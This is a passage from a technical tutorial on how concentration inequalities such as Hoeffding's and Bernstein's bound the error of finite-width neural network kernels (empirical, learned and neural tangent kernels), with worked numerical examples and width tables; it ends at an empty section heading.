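# Concentration bounds for neural network kernels: Hoeffding, Bernstein and the role of width

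## A kernel as an average over neurons

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the sum; the result is its activation. Two inputs, such as two photographs, produce two lists of activations in any given layer. Multiplying the lists neuron by neuron and averaging the products gives a number that measures how similarly the layer responds to the two inputs. A kernel is a function that assigns a number to every pair of inputs, such that the table of its values on any finite set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues. This average always meets that condition, so it is a kernel.

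Kernels also have a long history outside neural networks. Many statistical methods, including ridge regression, use the data only through inner products between pairs of points. Replacing the inner product with a kernel makes such a linear method nonlinear, as Chen and Yan (2022) explain in *Lecture 5*, from a course on high-dimensional probability. The method then needs a table of n² kernel values for n inputs. Averaging over a modest number of random neurons approximates the exact kernel with less computation, a technique called random features. Theorists, by contrast, often study a wide network through the fixed kernel that its layers approach as they widen. Both approaches introduce an error by replacing an expectation with a finite average or the reverse. Concentration inequalities, a family of theorems in probability, bound that error in terms of the number of neurons.

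### Features and the kernels they make

The simplest case is a network with two layers of weights and one row of neurons between them:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is an input of d numbers, wⱼ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight, and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. The *feature* of neuron j is its activation as a function of the input, φⱼ(x) = σ(wⱼ·x). The number of neurons, m, is the *width* of the layer. The *empirical kernel* is the average

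Kₘ(x, x′) = (1/m) Σⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′).

Before training, each wⱼ is usually drawn independently from the same distribution, most often a Gaussian. The *population kernel* K(x, x′) is the expectation of φ(x)φ(x′) for a single neuron from that distribution. It depends on the distribution and on σ, but not on the width or the particular weights drawn. The first name follows Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*; the second follows *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which calls the expectation the "population Gram matrix". If training then adjusts only the outgoing weights aⱼ, the network is exactly a random features model, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*.

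We can work through all of this by hand with three ReLU neurons and two unit-length inputs in the plane, x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Neuron | Weights | Feature on x | Feature on x′ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The empirical kernel at this pair is 1/3, or 0.333. For standard Gaussian weights the population kernel has a closed form, which Daniely and colleagues list for several activation functions. For plain ReLU and two unit vectors at angle θ it is

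K(x, x′) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / (2π).

Here cos θ is 0.6, so the population value is 0.339. The three-neuron average is off by only 0.005, but that is luck. When x is compared with itself, the same neurons give (1 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.417 against a population value of 0.5, an error of 0.083.

The *learned kernel* is the same average taken over the neurons after training. It has the same formula as the empirical kernel, but the neurons are no longer independent draws, because gradient descent has adjusted all of them in response to the same data and to one another's output. The learned kernel can also depend on the task. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that the kernel of an infinitely wide network with limited training data does not depend on the training targets, whereas in feature learning the kernel adapts to them.

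### One outer product for each neuron

With n inputs there are n² kernel values, and it helps to handle them together. Write zⱼ for the vector of neuron j's activations on the n inputs. The product zⱼzⱼᵀ, an outer product, is the n by n table whose entry in row i and column k is the neuron's activation on input i times its activation on input k. Averaging these tables gives the whole kernel matrix at once:

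Kₘ = (1/m) Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ.

In the example, the three vectors are (1, 1), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The sum of their outer products has 1.25 on the diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, and dividing by three gives the values 0.417 and 0.333 from above.

Each outer product has rank one and equals the population kernel matrix K in expectation. Chen and Yan use this form, in which one random neuron gives an unbiased but very crude estimate of the entire matrix, and m neurons give m independent estimates to average. The average has rank at most m, so a layer with fewer neurons than inputs has a singular kernel matrix, with smallest eigenvalue zero, even if the smallest eigenvalue of K is well above zero. The estimates are independent across neurons, but all n² entries of one outer product come from the same weight vector, so the errors in different entries of Kₘ tend to be correlated.

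### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK). For two inputs, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to all the network's parameters. It determines how far a small gradient descent step on one input moves the output at the other.

For the two-layer network the gradients are short enough to write down. The derivative of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is φⱼ(x)/√m, and the derivative with respect to wⱼ is aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m, where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Multiplying the gradients at x and x′ and summing over all parameters gives

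(1/m) Σⱼ [ φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) (x·x′) ].

This is the expression in Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, up to scaling constants. The term in brackets depends only on the weights of neuron j, so at initialisation the NTK of a two-layer network is again an average of m independent terms. Its first part is the empirical kernel. For ReLU, only neurons active on both inputs contribute to the second part. In the example, only neuron 1 is active on both, so with outgoing weights of plus or minus one the second part is 0.6/3 = 0.2 and the NTK is 0.533. The expectation of the second part is (x·x′)(π − θ)/(2π). *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) starts from this formula. In the example the expectation is 0.211, which gives a population NTK of 0.550.

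Deeper networks break the pattern, because a neuron in the second hidden layer receives the random output of the first.

### Three kinds of sampling

A table of activations with n rows for inputs and m columns for neurons can be random in more than one way, and papers do not always specify which one they assume.

Most theorems about initialisation treat the weights as random and the inputs as fixed. The m weight vectors are the sample, the expectation is the population kernel, and the error shrinks as m grows. If the inputs are also random, the vectors z₁, …, zₘ are no longer independent because they all contain the same random inputs. The remedy is to condition on the inputs before using the independence of the weights, as *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) does.

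When the weights are fixed and n inputs are drawn from a larger population, such as all natural images, the inputs can be used to estimate a summary over the whole input distribution. This summary could be the average squared kernel value or the m by m matrix of average products between pairs of neurons. The expectation is the value of that summary for the fixed layer, and the estimate improves as n grows. More inputs don't improve the kernel value at a given pair, because that value is not an average over inputs.

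The randomness can also come from choosing which neurons to record. A neuroscientist with an electrode array, or an engineer who saves only some of a model's activations, samples m neurons from an existing layer. The expectation is then the kernel of the full layer. If two of the three neurons in the example are chosen at random, the three possible pairs give kernel values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.333, which is the full layer's kernel value; the population value is 0.339. Recording all three neurons would remove the sampling error, but the result would still be 0.333. The argument does not depend on how the layer was produced, so it also holds for a trained layer, where the expectation is the learned kernel.

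In practice, both inputs and neurons are often sampled. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) models a recording as a random submatrix of a much larger table, with rows and columns chosen independently. Correcting for one kind of sampling does not correct for the other. A companion paper from the same group, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), shows that a standard similarity score between two sets of neurons, even when corrected for the finite number of inputs, can be arbitrarily low for perfectly aligned representations if too few neurons are recorded.

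A failure probability of one percent is therefore ambiguous unless the source of randomness is specified. It may refer to one in a hundred random initialisations, sets of inputs, or selections of neurons.

### What a concentration inequality promises

For a pair of inputs fixed in advance, a concentration inequality guarantees that at width m, the error |Kₘ(x, x′) − K(x, x′)| is at most t, except with probability δ. An explicit formula relates m, t and δ, so any two determine the third. In the basic case of bounded features, t falls like 1/√m and depends on δ only through a logarithm. Halving t then takes four times as many neurons, while cutting δ from one in a hundred to one in a million takes fewer than three times as many.

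A limit theorem gives no such formula. In the best-known example for neural network kernels, Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a randomly initialised network converges in probability to a fixed kernel as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity. This means that, for any tolerance t, the chance of an error larger than t goes to zero. The theorem does not give the rate, so it implies nothing about a layer of 4,096 neurons. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) drew this contrast in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, where they proved a finite-width version for ReLU networks, with a minimum width that depends on the depth, the error and δ. Their theorem shows how the required width grows, but it leaves a constant unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate an actual width.

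By the central limit theorem, the error at large m is roughly Gaussian with a known spread. However, the standard guarantee is that this approximation is accurate only to order 1/√m, which at a width of 10,000 is too weak to establish a failure probability much below one percent. Concentration inequalities bound the tail directly, without the approximation.

### Three measures of error, and when a bound is informative

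There are several ways to measure the error in a kernel matrix. The simplest are the error in one entry, which covers a single pair of inputs, and the largest error over all entries, which covers every pair. Another is the operator norm of Kₘ − K, the largest factor by which this matrix stretches a vector. Corresponding eigenvalues of Kₘ and K cannot differ by more than this norm, so it matters whenever a method inverts the kernel matrix or uses its eigenvalues.

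In the three-neuron example, the difference matrix has −0.083 on the diagonal and −0.005 off it, so the largest error in any entry is 0.083, and the operator norm is 0.089. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix drops by about half, from 0.161 to 0.083, even though the off-diagonal entry, which compares x with x′, is off by only 0.005.

The operator norm is at least as large as the largest entry and at most n times as large. If every entry is accurate to 0.03 on 1,000 inputs, the operator norm of the error could still be as high as 30, which happens when all the errors have the same size and sign. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) bounds the error entry by entry, and the resulting width requirement grows like n² log(n/δ), divided by the square of the smallest eigenvalue of the population matrix. Inequalities that treat each outer product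 as a single random matrix, such as those in Joel Tropp's *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), replace n² with n times the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which is noticeably smaller unless the matrix is close to rank one.

A bound is *informative* if it is smaller than the quantity or difference to be resolved. With sign features, each neuron outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, and the population kernel of two inputs at angle θ is 1 − 2θ/π. Suppose the task is to distinguish a pair of inputs at 60 degrees, with kernel value 0.333, from a pair at 70 degrees, with kernel value 0.222. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest of the concentration bounds, gives t = √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) for these features. With δ at one percent and three neurons, t is 1.88, which is vacuous because an average of +1s and −1s cannot differ from 0.333 by more than 1.333. With 100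 neurons, t is 0.33, which excludes some values but is still about three times the gap between the two pairs.

At a width of 10,000 the bound falls to 0.033, which is less than half the gap, so the two empirical values are in the right order with probability at least 98 percent (each pair exceeds its bound with probability at most one percent). About 3,400 neurons would be enough for the same guarantee, but separating 60 degrees from 61 would take about 343,000.

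## One pair of inputs: Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds

Suppose we fix a pair of inputs, x and x′, before drawing the weights. Let Xⱼ = φⱼ(x)φⱼ(x′) be neuron j's product, with expectation k = K(x, x′) and variance v. We want to know how large m must be for the average of the m products to lie within t of k with probability at least 1 − δ.

The variance alone gives a crude bound. The average has variance v/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of an error of at least t is at most v/(mt²), and a width of v/(δt²) is enough. Sign features, which *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2018) lists among its examples of random features, are a simple case. The product is +1 if a neuron gives both inputs the same sign and −1 otherwise. Its square is always 1, so v = 1 − k². For perpendicular inputs, k is 0 and v is 1. With t = 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality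 requires a million neurons for δ = 0.01 and ten billion for δ at one in a million. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities replace the factor 1/δ with a logarithm.

### Hoeffding's bound

*Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1963) derives tail bounds for sums of independent variables using little more than the interval in which each variable lies. *Efficient approximation of kernel functions* (Bagchi, 2020) applies the argument below to a random-feature kernel at a single pair of inputs.

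Start with errors in one direction, and let λ be any positive number. The average exceeds k by at least t exactly when exp(λ Σⱼ(Xⱼ − k)) is at least exp(λmt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Hence

P(Kₘ − k ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λmt) · E exp(λ Σⱼ(Xⱼ − k)).

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent variables the expectation of a product is the product of the expectations. If the neurons also share one distribution, all m factors are equal and the right-hand side becomes

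exp(−λmt) · [E exp(λ(X − k))]ᵐ.

The expectation in brackets is the exponential moment of one centred product. Everything now depends on how fast it grows with λ.

If no feature exceeds B in absolute value, the product lies between −B² and B². Hoeffding's lemma applies to bounded variables like this one. If Y has mean zero and lies in an interval of length r, then E exp(λY) ≤ exp(λ²r²/8). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Rigollet and Hütter, 2023) gives a short proof. Let ψ(λ) = log E exp(λY). Then ψ(0) = 0, and ψ′(0) = 0 because Y has mean zero. The second derivative ψ″(λ) is the variance Y would have if each of its values y were reweighted in proportion to exp(λy). Reweighting keeps Y in the same interval, and a variable in an interval of length r has variance at most r²/4. So ψ″ is at most r²/4, and integrating twice from 0 gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²r²/8.

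Here r is 2B², so the exponential moment is at most exp(λ²B⁴/2), and the tail probability is at most exp(−λmt + mλ²B⁴/2) for every positive λ. The best choice is λ = t/B⁴, which gives exp(−mt²/(2B⁴)). The same argument applied to −X covers errors in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives

P(|Kₘ − k| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−mt²/(2B⁴)).

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for the width, we find that m ≥ 2B⁴ ln(2/δ)/t² is sufficient. For sign features B is 1, so with t and δ both at 0.01 the sufficient width is 2 × ln 200 / 0.0001, or about 106,000 neurons. This holds for every k.

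Textbooks often state the inequality for mean-zero variables of absolute value at most a, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) does. Substituting X − k into that version gives a valid bound, but one looser than necessary. At k = 0.99 the centred product can be as low as −1.99, which raises the required width to almost 420,000. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the length of the interval containing the variable, not its largest distance from the mean. Nonnegative features therefore need only a quarter as many neurons at the same B, because their product lies between 0 and B², an interval half as long.

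### Bernstein's bound

Hoeffding's lemma replaces the variance of the product with the largest variance that the interval allows. For sign features at k = 0, this doesn't loosen the bound, since the product's variance is already 1. At k = 0.99, an angle of 0.9 degrees, only one neuron in 200 gives the two inputs different signs, so the variance is 0.0199, about fifty times smaller than the value in the lemma. Bernstein's inequality takes this smaller variance into account.

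The derivation in Bandeira and colleagues changes only the step that bounds the exponential moment. Let Y = X − k, with |Y| ≤ a and variance v, and expand exp(λY) as a power series. The first-order term has expectation zero. For every power r ≥ 2, |Y|ʳ is at most aʳ⁻²Y², so its expectation is at most aʳ⁻²v. The variance enters here, as a factor in every remaining term. Summing the series gives

E exp(λY) ≤ 1 + (v/a²)(exp(λa) − 1 − λa) ≤ exp[(v/a²)(exp(λa) − 1 − λa)],

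where the second inequality uses 1 + z ≤ exp(z). Markov's inequality and independence work as before, and the best λ is now ln(1 + at/v)/a. With u = at/v, the bound on errors in one direction is

exp(−m(v/a²)[(1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u]),

a result known as Bennett's inequality. The bracket is at least u²/(2 + 2u/3), and substituting this simpler expression gives Bernstein's inequality:

P(|Kₘ − k| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−mt²/(2v + (2/3)at)).

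A width of (2v + (2/3)at) ln(2/δ)/t² is therefore sufficient.

The two terms in the denominator are equal at t = 3v/a. For smaller errors the variance term dominates, and the required width grows like v/t². For larger errors the range term (2/3)at dominates, so the width grows like a/t and reducing the variance further barely lowers it. With sign features a is 1 + |k|, so the crossover is at t = 3(1 − |k|), which is 0.03 at k = 0.99 and 0.003 at k = 0.999. For t = 0.01, the range term therefore accounts for a quarter of the required width at k = 0.99 and about three quarters at k = 0.999.

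The table gives the widths for t = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The last column treats the error as exactly Gaussian with variance v/m.

| Angle | k | Variance v | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 105,967 | 106,320 | 66,349 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0.75 | 105,967 | 80,005 | 49,762 |
| 9° | 0.9 | 0.19 | 105,967 | 20,805 | 12,607 |
| 0.9° | 0.99 | 0.0199 | 105,967 | 2,812 | 1,321 |
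| 0.09° | 0.999 | 0.001999 | 105,967 | 918 | 133 |

At k = 0, Bernstein's bound is slightly worse than Hoeffding's, requiring about 350 more neurons, because it adds a range term to a variance that is already at its maximum. It becomes better once |k| exceeds about 0.06. In a layer of 4,096 sign neurons, Hoeffding's bound on the error at one percent failure probability is 0.051 for every pair. Bernstein's bound at k = 0.99 is 0.0081, small enough to distinguish that pair from one at k = 0.95.

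Bernstein's bound requires the variance or an upper limit on it. For sign features the variance follows from k, but k may be the quantity we want to measure, and a variance estimated from data has its own error.

The variance also depends on the features, and it can differ greatly between two sets of features with the same population kernel. Sutherland and Schneider (2015), in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features*, compared two ways of approximating the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2s²)), by sines and cosines of random projections of the input. One version uses a sine and a cosine for each random frequency, and each pair's contribution has variance (1 − k²)²/2, which vanishes quickly as k approaches 1. The other version uses a single cosine with a random phase, which adds a variance of 1/2 at every k. At k = 0.99, again with t and δ at 0.01, Bernstein's bound requires 724 frequencies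 (1,448 features) for the paired version and about 54,000 features for the random-phase version. At the time, all three machine learning libraries that Sutherland and Schneider knew to offer the method used the random-phase version.

### Comparison with the normal approximation

A Gaussian variable lies more than 2.576 standard deviations from its mean one percent of the time, so the normal approximation gives a width of 2.576²v/t². At k = 0 this is about 66,000 neurons, and Hoeffding's bound requires 1.6 times as many.

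Almost all of this factor comes from Markov's inequality rather than Hoeffding's lemma. For a fair ±1 variable, the lemma replaces the exponential moment cosh λ with exp(λ²/2), and at the λ used here, 0.01, the two are practically equal. For an exactly Gaussian error, applying Markov's inequality to the exponential moment bounds the probability of an error larger than u standard deviations by 2 exp(−u²/2). The true probability is smaller, at most √(2/π) exp(−u²/2)/u, as Rigollet and Hütter prove. With 106,000 neurons, u is 3.26, and the actual failure probability is about 0.11 percent, while Hoeffding's bound gives one percent. The ratio of the width Hoeffding's bound requires to the width actually needed falls from 1.6 at δ = 0.01 to 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

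At k = 0.99 Bernstein's inequality requires 2.1 times the width that the normal approximation does, but the normal approximation is unreliable here. Sign features allow an exact check, because the number of neurons that give the two inputs different signs has a binomial distribution. At a width of 1,390 the approximation gives a failure probability of 0.8 percent, while the exact value is 1.2 percent. The exact probability stays below one percent from a width of 1,500 on, so Bernstein's 2,812 is a little under twice what is needed. The factor of 2 for errors in both directions is unnecessary, because an average of +1s and −1s cannot exceed 1 and so cannot overshoot 0.99 by more than 0.01. Dropping that factor and using Bennett's inequality directly reduces the required width to about 2,370. This again leaves an excess factor of about 1.6, which comes from Markov's inequality.

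The normal approximation fails badly for closer pairs. At k = 0.999 it gives a width of 133, but in a layer that narrow, a single neuron that separates the inputs pushes the error over 0.01, which happens in 6.4 percent of random draws. The exact failure probability stays below one percent once the width reaches 364, while Bernstein's bound gives 918.

Probabilists have also tightened the guaranteed bounds to bring them closer to the true Gaussian tail. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted "missing factors" of the kind that separate exp(−u²/2) from the Gaussian tail. Austern and Mackey (2022), in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, prove that even a leading later bound of this type, by Bentkus and two co-workers, converges to at least twice the Gaussian tail. Austern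 and Mackey's own bound holds at every sample size and converges to the exact tail. It adds to the Gaussian probability a correction proportional to the length of the interval divided by √(mv).

For sign features at k = 0, this theorem requires about 75,000 neurons, only 13 percent more than the normal approximation. But evaluating it requires a computer, and the simplified formula that Austern and Mackey derive from it requires a little over 107,000 neurons, no better than Hoeffding's bound. At k = 0.99, the small variance inflates the correction, which at a width of 2,800 is already larger than the target failure probability, so Bernstein's bound is still the better choice there.

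For a single pair, the classical bounds overstate the necessary width by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.5, provided one uses the variance where it is small. Hoeffding's bound overstates it far more for a nearly identical pair, by a factor of 70 at k = 0.99. When a bound of this kind is too loose to be informative about a real layer, the inequality itself is rarely the cause.

### Sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables

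Both derivations so far assume a finite bound B. Many features are unbounded, including ReLU with Gaussian weights, and for these a condition on the tails replaces the bound.

A variable U is *sub-Gaussian* if E exp(U²/g²) ≤ 2 for some finite g, and *sub-exponential* if E exp(|U|/g) ≤ 2 for some finite g. In each case, the smallest such g is the variable's scale. *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (Vershynin, 2016) lists several equivalent definitions. Markov's inequality gives P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/g²) from the first condition and P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/g) from the second. A variable of absolute value at most B is sub-Gaussian with scale at most B/√(ln 2), about 1.2B. A standard Gaussian has scale √(8/3), about 1.63.

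For the proofs, sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential variables differ mainly in their exponential moments. If U is sub-Gaussian with mean zero, E exp(λU) is at most exp(cg²λ²) for every λ, where c is an absolute constant. For a sub-exponential variable, a bound of this form holds only for λ near zero, and the exponential moment may be infinite for larger |λ|.

A kernel is an average of products, so what matters is the tail of a product. Let U and V be sub-Gaussian with scales g and h. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers,

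|UV|/(gh) ≤ U²/(2g²) + V²/(2h²).

Take exponentials, then expectations, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the product on the right:

E exp(|UV|/(gh)) ≤ √(E exp(U²/g²) · E exp(V²/h²)) ≤ √(2 · 2) = 2.

So UV is sub-exponential with scale at most gh. The argument does not require U and V to be independent, which is essential because the two activations in a product come from the same neuron and share its weights.

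### ReLU features with Gaussian weights

If an input x has unit length and the weights w are standard Gaussian, then w·x is a standard Gaussian variable. The ReLU feature max(0, w·x) is at most |w·x|, so it is sub-Gaussian, and the product of two such features is sub-exponential with scale at most 8/3.

The product is not sub-Gaussian, as one can see by comparing an input with itself. Half of the time the feature is zero, and the rest of the time its square is the square of a Gaussian. The exponential moment is therefore

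E exp(λX) = 1/2 + 1/(2√(1 − 2λ)) for λ < 1/2,

and it is infinite from λ = 1/2 on. The same happens for two unit inputs at an angle θ, with a threshold of 1/(1 + cos θ). For weights of a given length, the product is largest when w points halfway between the inputs, where it equals ‖w‖²(1 + cos θ)/2. Once λ reaches the threshold, the exponential of λ times this value grows at least as fast as the Gaussian density exp(−‖w‖²/2) shrinks. For the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the previous section, the threshold is 0.625.

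Hoeffding's bound does not apply, because there is no interval to put into the lemma. Vershynin also gives a version for sub-Gaussian variables without a finite range, but it requires the exponential moment to stay below exp(cg²λ²) at every λ, so it fails too. Bernstein's argument survives because it can make do with small λ. Suppose that

E exp(λ(X − k)) ≤ exp(sλ²/2) whenever |λ| ≤ λ₀.

By Markov's inequality and independence, the probability of an error of at least t in one direction is at most exp(−λmt + msλ²/2). The best λ is t/s, which is allowed if t is at most sλ₀. The bound is then exp(−mt²/(2s)), the same as for Gaussian terms with variance s. If t is larger, the best allowed value is λ₀, and the bound becomes exp(−mλ₀t/2), which falls only exponentially in t. Vershynin explains why both regimes are necessary. The Gaussian regime comes from the central limit theorem, and the exponential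 one is unavoidable because even a single term has an exponential tail. In a neural network, that term would be a neuron with a rare large activation.

For an input compared with itself, k is 0.5 and the variance is 1.25. The formula for the exponential moment shows that the condition holds with s = 1.35 and λ₀ = 0.05, which puts errors up to 0.0675 in the Gaussian regime. With t and δ both 0.01, the required width is 2 × 1.35 × ln 200 / 0.0001, or about 143,000 neurons. This is 1.7 times the 83,000 required under the normal approximation, a ratio not much worse than for bounded features. The condition also holds with s = 2.03 and λ₀ = 0.25, which extends the Gaussian regime to errors just above 0.5. Since k is 0.5, any informative bound on this kernel value stays within that regime.

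ReLU and sign features also differ in which pairs of inputs have kernel values that are hard to estimate. When an input is paired with itself, a layer of sign neurons gives exactly 1 for any weights. With ReLU neurons, the variance is 1.25 for the same pairing and only 0.72 for the pair with cos θ = 0.6.

General-purpose constants can make the required width much larger than necessary. Rigollet and Hütter prove, with explicit constants, that the centred square of any mean-zero sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential. When an input is compared with itself, a neuron without an activation function contributes the square of a standard Gaussian. For this variable, their lemma gives s = 256 and a required width of 27 million. Bandeira and colleagues compute the exponential moment of the same variable directly and get s = 4, which reduces the required width to 424,000. Both results have the right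 dependence on t and δ. But most theorems about sub-exponential variables leave the absolute constant unspecified, so they cannot be used to check whether a particular layer is wide enough.

### What happens when a premise fails

If the neurons are independent, the exponential moment of the sum is a product of m factors. If a layer instead consists of groups of c identical neurons, with weights independent across groups, it has only m/c independent products, so the exponent in either bound shrinks by a factor of c. If all the neurons are identical, the average is a single product, and for sign features at k = 0 the error is exactly 1 at any width. Hoeffding extended the inequality to the dependent terms of U-statistics, which average a function over all pairs, or larger subsets, of an independent sample. Gradient descent creates dependence that is harder to handle.

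Whether the neurons are identically distributed affects the value around which the average concentrates more than it affects the size of the error. If the product of neuron j lies in an interval of length rⱼ, Hoeffding's bound still holds without identical distribution, in the form 2 exp(−2m²t²/Σⱼrⱼ²). The average then concentrates around the mean of the m separate expectations, which may not be the intended kernel. For example, if half of the ReLU neurons in a layer have weights with twice the usual standard deviation, their products are four times as large on average, and the empirical kernel concentrates around 2.5 times the usual population kernel.

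The logarithm of 1/δ comes from the condition on the tails. Many theorems assume bounded features, including Rudi and Rosasco's result on ridge regression, which covers cosine features but not ReLU features with Gaussian weights. For a single pair of inputs, it is enough that the product of the features is sub-exponential, as shown above. If the product is only known to have finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality still applies, but with a factor of 1/δ instead of the logarithm. If the weights have tails as heavy as those of a Cauchy distribution, the expectation of a squared ReLU feature is infinite, so there is no population kernel value for the average to approach.

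Finally, the choice of inputs must not depend on the weights. If the inputs have more dimensions than the layer has neurons, someone who has seen the weights can pick two almost perpendicular inputs on which every sign neuron outputs +1. They can choose x so that every w·x equals 1, then form x′ by adding a small multiple of x to a long vector perpendicular to all the weights. The empirical kernel at this pair is 1, while the population kernel is close to 0. Neither inequality rules this out, because each limits the chance of an error only at a pair fixed in advance.

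## How the size of activations enters the bound

Hoeffding's bound for one kernel value requires a width of 2B⁴ ln(2/δ)/t², so doubling the largest possible activation, B, multiplies the required width by sixteen. The fourth power arises because a product of two activations can be as large as B², and Hoeffding's lemma squares the length of the interval that contains the product.

Part of this dependence is only a matter of units. Suppose we multiply every activation in the layer by ten. B⁴ grows by a factor of 10,000, but every kernel value grows by a factor of 100, so an error of 0.01 in the old kernel corresponds to an error of 1 in the new one. The t² in the denominator therefore also grows by a factor of 10,000, and the required width stays the same. To remove the units, write the error as a fraction ε of the kernel value, t = εk. The sufficient width becomes

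m ≥ 2 (B²/k)² ln(2/δ)/ε².

The bound depends on the size of the activations only through the ratio B²/k, the largest possible product divided by the average product. When an input is compared with itself, the product is a square and lies between 0 and B², so the leading 2 becomes 1/2. The ratio is then at least 1, and it equals 1 for sign features. For two different inputs, k may be close to zero, so it is better to replace k in the ratio with the geometric mean of K(x, x) and K(x′, x′), which the kernel value cannot exceed.

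### A sparse feature

Suppose each neuron is active on an input x with probability p = 0.01, always at the same level, and zero otherwise. For K(x, x) to equal 1, the active level must be 10. The product is then 100 for one neuron in a hundred and 0 for the rest, so B²/k is 100. With t = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the required widths are:

- Hoeffding: 100² × ln 200 / (2 × 0.01), or about 2.6 million neurons
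- Bernstein, with variance 99 and a largest deviation from the mean of 99: (198 + 6.6) × ln 200 / 0.01, or about 108,000
- Normal approximation: 2.576² × 99 / 0.01, or about 66,000

Hoeffding's lemma allows for a variance of 2,500, which the product would have if half the neurons were active at this level. The true variance is about 25 times smaller, which explains almost all of the difference between the first two numbers. Bernstein's range term adds only three percent here.

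The comparison is clearer if we count only active neurons. The normal approximation requires about 660 of them on average, Bernstein's bound 1,080 and Hoeffding's 26,500. The first two counts barely change as p shrinks, so the corresponding widths grow like 1/p, whereas Hoeffding's width grows like 1/p². At p = 0.001, Hoeffding's bound requires a width of 265 million neurons, compared with 1.1 million for Bernstein's.

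The gap is even wider for two inputs that activate neurons independently of each other. The product is nonzero for one neuron in 10,000, k is 0.01 and the variance is 1. Hoeffding's bound still requires 2.6 million neurons for t = 0.1, because the interval is the same, but Bernstein's requires only 4,600. About three quarters of those 4,600 come from the range term, so Bernstein's bound also depends on B, but only through B².

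The variance also has a scale-free form. Let κ be the feature's kurtosis computed without subtracting the mean, which is its mean fourth power divided by the square of its mean square. When an input is compared with itself, v/k² is exactly κ − 1. Since φ⁴ is at most B²φ², κ is at most B²/k. Sign features have a κ of 1, Gaussian activations 3, and ReLU features with Gaussian weights 6. For the sparse feature, κ is 100, which equals its B²/k. The width required by Hoeffding's bound depends on the square of B²/k, while the main term in the width required by Bernstein's depends on κ to the first power.

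### Bounding a single neuron

The simplest way to get a finite B is to use an activation function that saturates, such as tanh or the sign function, which never exceed 1 in absolute value, whatever the weights or the input. But a small B does not guarantee a small B²/k. If the weighted sums that enter a tanh layer have a standard deviation of 0.1, the features have a mean square of 0.0098, and B²/k is 102, slightly worse than for the sparse feature. Hoeffding's bound uses B = 1 even though no neuron is likely to come anywhere near that value.

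If the activation function does not saturate, one can still bound its output by bounding the weights and inputs. When its slope is at most L (a Lipschitz condition), |σ(w·x)| ≤ |σ(0)| + L‖w‖‖x‖. Gaussian weights have no maximum length, but weights drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d behave almost identically in high dimensions. With these weights, ReLU and a unit-length input give B = √d. The kernel value k = K(x, x) is 1/2, so B²/k = 2d. The activation reaches B only when w points exactly along x, which practically never happens.

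The table compares these features for an input paired with itself, at a relative error of 10 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent.

| Feature | B²/k | κ | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh, small weighted sums | 102 | 2.9 | 2.8 million | 5,600 | 1,300 |
| Sparse, p = 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2.6 million | 108,000 | 66,000 |
| ReLU, weights on a sphere, d = 1,000 | 2,000 | 6.0 | 1.06 billion | 76,000 | 3,300 |

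In the ReLU row, even Bernstein's bound is far too large, because 93 percent of it comes from the range term. Gaussian weights are unbounded, yet the exponential-moment calculation for ReLU in the previous section gives a width of only 5,700 for the same error. Knowing something about the tails is therefore more useful than having a worst-case bound that grows with the input dimension.

### A feature redesigned to have a bound

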